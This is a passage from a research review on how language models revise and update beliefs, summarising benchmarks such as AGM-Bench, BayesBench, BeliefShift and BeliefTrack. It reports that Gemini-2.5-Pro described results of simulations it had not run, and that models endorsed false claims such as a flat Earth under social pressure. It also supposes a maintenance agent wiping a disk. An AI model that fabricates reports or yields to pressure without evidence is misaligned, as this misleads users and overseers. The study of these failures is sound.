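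Other studies use the model's choice among fixed answers, which is closer to plain belief, or the probability it assigns to each option when it answers. Some have a second language model estimate the first one's beliefs from its reasoning, and some infer beliefs from actions. A few examine internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. These methods can give different results for the same model. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in the early rounds of strategic games, models' internal beliefs changed in a more Bayesian way than their stated beliefs.

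A finding about stated confidence therefore may not apply to actions. For example, a maintenance agent might give a good answer, such as a credence of 0.09 in B (the backup is intact), and still wipe the disk. Hase and colleagues also doubt that language models have coherent beliefs to revise. If they are right, these studies measure only how consistent a model's output is.

### Revising plain beliefs

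*AGM-Bench*, a benchmark from 2026, tests seven models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on 2,400 synthetic reasoning problems. It covers six AGM postulates (success, consistency, inclusion, vacuity, extensionality and preservation) and the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. All seven models usually accepted the new information (success) and didn't contradict themselves (consistency). But they systematically violated inclusion and preservation, which together stop an agent from changing its beliefs more than the new information requires.

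The models did worse when they had to revise repeatedly. They kept relying on information that a later message had retracted, and they dropped beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. The two named models, both trained to reason before answering, did better than ordinary chat models on single revisions but got worse faster as revisions accumulated.

A high success rate is weak evidence of good revision, because a model that accepts whatever it read last will also have one. Lin and Kelly proved that an agent with graded beliefs and a sensible acceptance rule must sometimes violate inclusion or preservation, but this hardly excuses violations on synthetic logic problems, where probabilities play little part. It also doesn't excuse relying on retracted information. The same models were too rigid about some beliefs and too ready to drop others, so making them revise all beliefs more readily,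 or less, would fix one fault and worsen the other.

*ReviseQA* (Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona) also adds and removes facts and rules over several turns, and reports that models often fail to stay logically consistent. This may not conflict with the high consistency scores in *AGM-Bench*. The AGM consistency postulate requires only that the new beliefs don't contradict one another, so a model can satisfy it while still believing a conclusion whose premises have been removed.

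An older benchmark suggested that models trade one fault for the other. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, built a dataset called Belief-R and tested about 30 models on it, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3 70B. In one problem, a student studies late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and she has one. The model should conclude that she will study late. It then reads a third premise, which comes in one of two versions:

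- If the library stays open, she will study late. The expected answer is now that she may or may not study late, because the library might be closed.
- If she has textbooks to read, she will study late. The expected answer is still that she will study late, because this is just another reason to do so.

The dataset has 1,074 problems that call for an update and 670 that don't. Models that did better on the first group usually did worse on the second, and better prompts didn't help much. Such a trade-off can arise without any skill at revision, because a model that always answers "she may or may not" would get every problem in the first group right and every problem in the second wrong.

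The expected answers are also open to dispute. The first two premises still logically imply that she will study late, even after the premise about the library is added. That premise contradicts nothing the agent believes, so under the preservation postulate the agent should keep its conclusion. Wilie and colleagues based their answers on how most people read such a premise, as a hint that the library might close. A helpful assistant should read it that way too, but the researchers asked what "necessarily" follows, and some models that seemed too rigid may have taken the question literally.

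### Updating degrees of belief

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested seven models: Llama 3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. In the simplest task, a model sees 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias, one at a time, and predicts the next flip after each. Samanta and colleagues treat the probability the model assigns to the answer "heads" as its belief. A Bayesian agent that starts out considering every bias equally likely would give heads a probability of

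(1 + number of heads) / (2 + number of flips)

After 15 heads in 20 flips, Bayes' rule with a uniform prior gives a probability of 16/22, or about 0.73, that the next flip is heads. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction, and the larger models distinguished the coins more clearly. But the smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1.

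The larger models may have been less overconfident than they look. The prompt asks for a prediction, and the best single prediction for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time is always heads. A model's 0.99 probability for "heads" might therefore reflect which answer is best rather than how likely the coin is to land heads. This ambiguity doesn't affect the result for the smaller models, whose probabilities moved too little under either interpretation.

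In a harder task, the models had to work out which of four types of user was rating a series of films and then predict that user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions. An agent would fail in a similar way if it concluded that the checking tool was faulty but still acted on its report.

Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, studied Llama-3.1-70B in two-player poker. They compared 1,084 of its beliefs about the opponent's hand with two standards, one based only on the cards and one that also took the opponent's actions into account. The model's beliefs were slightly closer to the cards-only standard. It gave a 17% probability that the opponent held a very weak hand, where the Bayesian calculation gave 66%.

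The model's updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the Bayesian updates was about 0.06, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Ilanyan and Jain describe this as near-fixed changes of belief that largely ignore how strong the evidence is. An agent with this fault can be too volatile when evidence is weak and too rigid when it is strong. For example, if it multiplies its odds by 4 whatever it learns, its response ratio is 2 for evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, and 0.5 for evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16.

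The poker result depends on an assumption about the opponent, because a large bet is strong evidence of a good hand only if the opponent rarely bluffs. Some of Llama-3.1-70B's deviations from the Bayesian calculation could be reasonable if they reflected a different assumption about the opponent's strategy, but that wouldn't explain why its updates were so large.

Akke and colleagues examined five models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, as they chose experiments in chemistry and biology. Each model proposed a batch of candidates, such as combinations of reaction conditions, saw the recorded results, and proposed another batch. A second language model read the first model's reasoning and estimated how probable the first model thought it was that each option belonged to the best candidate. The researchers also inferred the models' beliefs from the batches they proposed. The two estimates had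 a correlation of 0.76 across 13,484 pieces of reasoning, so the beliefs estimated from the models' reasoning were also reflected in the experiments they chose.

At every step, the models' beliefs moved more than their gain in certainty justified, and the corrected Martingale Scores were negative. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models overreacted to data, and they rule out entrenchment. The pattern was the same whether the prompt gave the real chemical names, replaced them with generic labels, or removed all the chemistry. The biggest change came after the first results, when the models largely abandoned their earlier beliefs.

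The evidence against entrenchment is strong, but it could reflect sound correction of overconfidence rather than overreaction. An agent that corrects its overconfidence by moving its credences from 0.1 to 0.3 and from 0.9 to 0.7 gets a Martingale Score of −0.5 and also fails the movement test. The large first step fits this explanation, but the excess movement at later steps fits it less well unless the models were still overconfident after seeing the first results.

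Filbry and colleagues obtained much better results by letting models reason before they answered. In their ProteinWorld task, a model must identify which of eight invented proteins it is testing. The prompt gives it the starting probabilities and the exact rules that govern the results of six possible experiments. They tested Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, Phi-4, Gemma-4-31B-it, Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it and Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B. Without reasoning, all five diverged from the Bayesian answer after a few experiments. By the end, each gave the correct protein a probability more than 30 percentage points lower, on average, than a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments did.

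With reasoning enabled, the two Gemma models and Qwen-3.6 came close to the exact answer, and their remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors. In a harder version of the task that has no exact formula, Gemini-2.5-Pro identified the need for a simulation, but without tools it reported results from simulations it hadn't run. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and nearly matched the Bayesian agent.

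These models can therefore apply Bayes' rule well when the prompt supplies every probability they need. A maintenance agent rarely has all of these probabilities, since somebody has to estimate how often a faulty tool raises a false alarm. The game of 20 Questions is closer to this situation, because the model must judge how likely each answer is for each animal. Reasoning improved all three models' results there too, and Gemma-4-31B-it stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. But the game measured each model against its own judgments, so a model could do well even if those judgments were poor.

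### Giving way without evidence

An agent can also change its mind when it has learned nothing relevant. If a user insists that the Earth is flat, and would be just as likely to say so if it were round, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agent's credence shouldn't change.

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, put this kind of pressure on 16 models. The autumn 2025 group was GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and DeepSeek's Chat and Reasoner. The February 2026 group was GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, previews of Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, and newer versions of the two DeepSeek models. Each model began by rejecting five false claims: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, and that 2 + 2 = 5.

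The researchers then tried to persuade the model without offering evidence for the claim. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model trained on text can't know anything, used its earlier concessions against it, and criticized the way it argued. Every model endorsed a false claim or suspended judgment about the truth in at least some conversations. The 2025 models typically gave in under the first or second kind of pressure. Some of the 2026 models resisted appeals to friendship and gave in only after longer arguments about knowledge or their own debating tactics.

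The argument about training data resembles undermining evidence, but the user only asserts that the data is bad. Even if the argument worked, it would support suspending judgment about nearly everything, including the user's claim, so it can't justify concluding that the Earth is flat.

The study shows that such failures happen but doesn't measure how often, because Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a failure at a given turn if it occurred in any run. They also grouped suspended judgment with endorsement, although endorsement is much worse. They told the models not to treat the claim as a hypothesis and excluded answers that did so openly, but a model could still have been playing along. A maintenance agent that wipes a disk does the same damage whether it is playing along or believes the backup is intact.

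*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) looked for both faults in conversations of 10 to 50 sessions. Its benchmark has 2,400 of these conversations, about health, politics, personal values and products. A simulated user sometimes changes their mind because of new evidence, and the model has to estimate the user's current views. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model tracks the user's beliefs, which is a different skill from revising its own.

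Myakala and colleagues report a trade-off between following real changes and resisting imaginary ones, but it appears only among the three strongest models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). With access to earlier sessions, GPT-4o scored 0.83 for following changes and 0.61 for resisting drift, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81. Among the other four models (Llama-3 8B and 70B, Mistral-Large and Gemini 1.5 Flash), those that scored higher on one measure also scored higher on the other.

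The drift score has a flaw. For sessions without new evidence, it measures how closely the direction of the model's change matches the direction of the user's, and subtracts the result from 1. If the user's views don't change at all, every model scores 1. If they change slightly, a model that follows them correctly gets a low score. Another of the benchmark's measures is easier to trust. It takes the share of sessions with new evidence in which the model's estimate changes noticeably, and subtracts the same share for sessions without new evidence. With access to earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, GPT-4o 0.42 and Llama-3 8B 0.19. All three changed their estimates more often when there was new evidence, but none consistently distinguished sessions with new evidence from those without.

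### Training and steering

In *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce both faults together. Their benchmark, BeliefTrack, gives a model a fixed list of hypotheses, and after each message the model must say which ones the evidence still allows. In one task, the hypotheses are things that could be wrong with an electrical circuit. A current in the main line, for example, rules out a dead battery and an open switch. In the other task, the model must find a hidden rule about groups of three numbers. A program works out the correct list at every step, so the answers can be scored without a judge.

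The benchmark counts three failures:

- The model changes its list although the new evidence is redundant.
- The model gives the wrong list after a message corrects an earlier piece of evidence.
- The model gives the right list normally, but the wrong one when the messages also contain irrelevant pressure, such as an appeal to authority.

The correction test resembles a case where a source is withdrawn. When a meter reading turns out to be wrong, the model has to restore the hypotheses that only that reading had excluded.

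Xu and colleagues then trained models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that responses with higher rewards become more likely. The reward was the number of hypotheses on both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number on at least one of the lists. If the correct list contained only "R1 open" and the model answered "R1 open" and "R2 shorted", the reward was 1/2. The table gives the percentage of cases that Qwen3.5-9B failed in each task.

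| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Rules: redundant evidence | Rules: correction | Rules: pressure | Circuits: redundant evidence | Circuits: correction | Circuits: pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0 | 60.0 | 83.7 | 43.2 | 62.7 | 95.4 |
| With instructions for tracking beliefs | 49.0 | 69.0 | 81.4 | 47.4 | 63.5 | 81.4 |
| Trained on rules | 6.0 | 8.0 | 18.6 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 34.9 |
| Trained on circuits | 31.0 | 34.0 | 41.9 | 12.1 | 15.9 | 16.3 |

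Instructions alone did little and sometimes made things worse. Training helped even on the task the model hadn't practised. It also helped the model ignore pressure, although the training examples contained none. Failures fell by 70.9% on average across both tasks, both kinds of training and a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The trained models kept their scores on two general tests of knowledge and mathematics.

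The original failure rates are higher than they would be for a single conversation, because Xu and colleagues ran each case three times and counted it as failed if any run failed. A rate of 60% could mean that as few as 20% of the runs failed. The comparison between versions is still fair, because they scored every version by the same rule.

Steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs, can also improve the model without retraining it. Xu and colleagues took cases that the trained model got right and the original got wrong, and calculated the average difference between the two models' activations just before they answered. Adding this difference to the original model's activations on new cases reduced failures by 46.1% on average. Failures with redundant evidence, corrections and pressure fell by 79%, 92% and 49% in the rule task, but only by 21%, 24% and 13% in the circuit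 task. Steering still requires a trained model to calculate the difference, so it doesn't remove the need for training.

Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained to disregard pressure could ignore a true correction in an angry message if it filters too much. The messages in BeliefTrack clearly separate evidence from everything else, but a real user may mix the two.

Bayesian teaching, which Linlu Qiu and colleagues published in 2026, is another form of further training. Filbry and colleagues describe it as fine-tuning a model to make Bayesian updates as evidence arrives. They group it with methods that assume models update badly by themselves, but they dispute that assumption for models that can reason and run code. Their own results support the assumption for the models they tested without reasoning, which needed some kind of help, but models that reasoned about ProteinWorld had little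 left to gain on that task.

### Why the results disagree

These studies have found models that barely update their beliefs, models that update them too much, and models that are almost exactly Bayesian. Much of the difference comes from the task. In ProteinWorld, the model has to calculate with probabilities from the prompt, while in poker it has to decide what a bet reveals about the player who made it. A model could be excellent at the first task and poor at the second.

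The balance between background knowledge and new data also matters. He and colleagues found entrenchment in models that reasoned about familiar questions and received no data between steps, so no new evidence could move them from their starting views. The models in the biochemistry study received new results at every step. Akke and colleagues point out that overreaction had previously appeared mostly in abstract tasks where models had no useful background knowledge. They found it even in models that knew the chemistry, which suggests that overreaction depends more on receiving new data than on lacking knowledge.

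The studies also differ in how the evidence arrives. Filbry and colleagues gave the model the complete list of ProteinWorld results each time they asked for its beliefs, while BeliefTrack, *AGM-Bench* and *ReviseQA* test models over a series of messages. In several studies, models did worse in long exchanges. Their updating became less Bayesian over the course of the strategic games, and in BeliefTrack, the untrained models failed more often when a correction came long after the original error. When Samanta and colleagues presented the same coin flips all at once, the smallest models behaved visibly differently, though the calibration problems remained. To address this, a designer can simply keep the evidence in a list and give the model the whole list whenever it has to decide.

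Different measures can classify the same behaviour differently. Ilanyan and Jain describe Llama-3.1-70B's large updates as inertia because their size did not depend on the strength of the evidence, but a test that compares how far beliefs move with how much certainty they gain could classify them as overreaction. BeliefTrack marks a list of hypotheses as wrong if even one is missing, while a correlation can be high even if every update is twice the proper size. The models also range from GPT-2, which Wilie and colleagues tested, to GPT-5.4, so two studies may differ only because they tested different generations of models.

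### Do ranks describe a language model's revisions?

As of October 2026, no study seems to have fitted a ranking function to a language model's revisions, although a single search of preprints could have missed one. BeliefTrack comes closest. The hypotheses a model lists as possible correspond to the worlds at rank 0, and Xu and colleagues also asked models to order all the hypotheses by plausibility. Sometimes a model put a correct hypothesis first but then left it off its list of possible ones, which no agent with a ranking function would do. An order also doesn't give the distances between ranks.

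Hild and Spohn's method could measure the distances, but it requires an agent that gives up one belief after another on request. The models in *AGM-Bench* kept relying on retracted information under repeated revision, so the method would probably produce contradictory measurements for them. Counting how many equally strong reports a model resists would be more practical. But ranks and log odds behave in almost the same way in simple cases, so a count wouldn't show which of the two describes the model better.

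Disjunctions would distinguish ranking functions from probabilities, because a ranking function gives "A or C" the lower of the two ranks, while probabilities add up. Go and Anderson (2026), in *What I Disbelieve*, tested this on people in six experiments, asking them to rate how strongly they disbelieved various propositions, with 0 for no disbelief. Except in a lottery task, participants followed the rule against disbelieving both a proposition and its negation. But they averaged the two ranks for a disjunction instead of taking the lower one, so somebody who disbelieved A to degree 2 and C to degree 6 would tend to disbelieve "A or C" to degree 4. Disbelieving "A or C" more than A alone breaks the laws of both probability and ranking theory. Experimenters could ask a language model the same questions, but its answers may fit neither theory.
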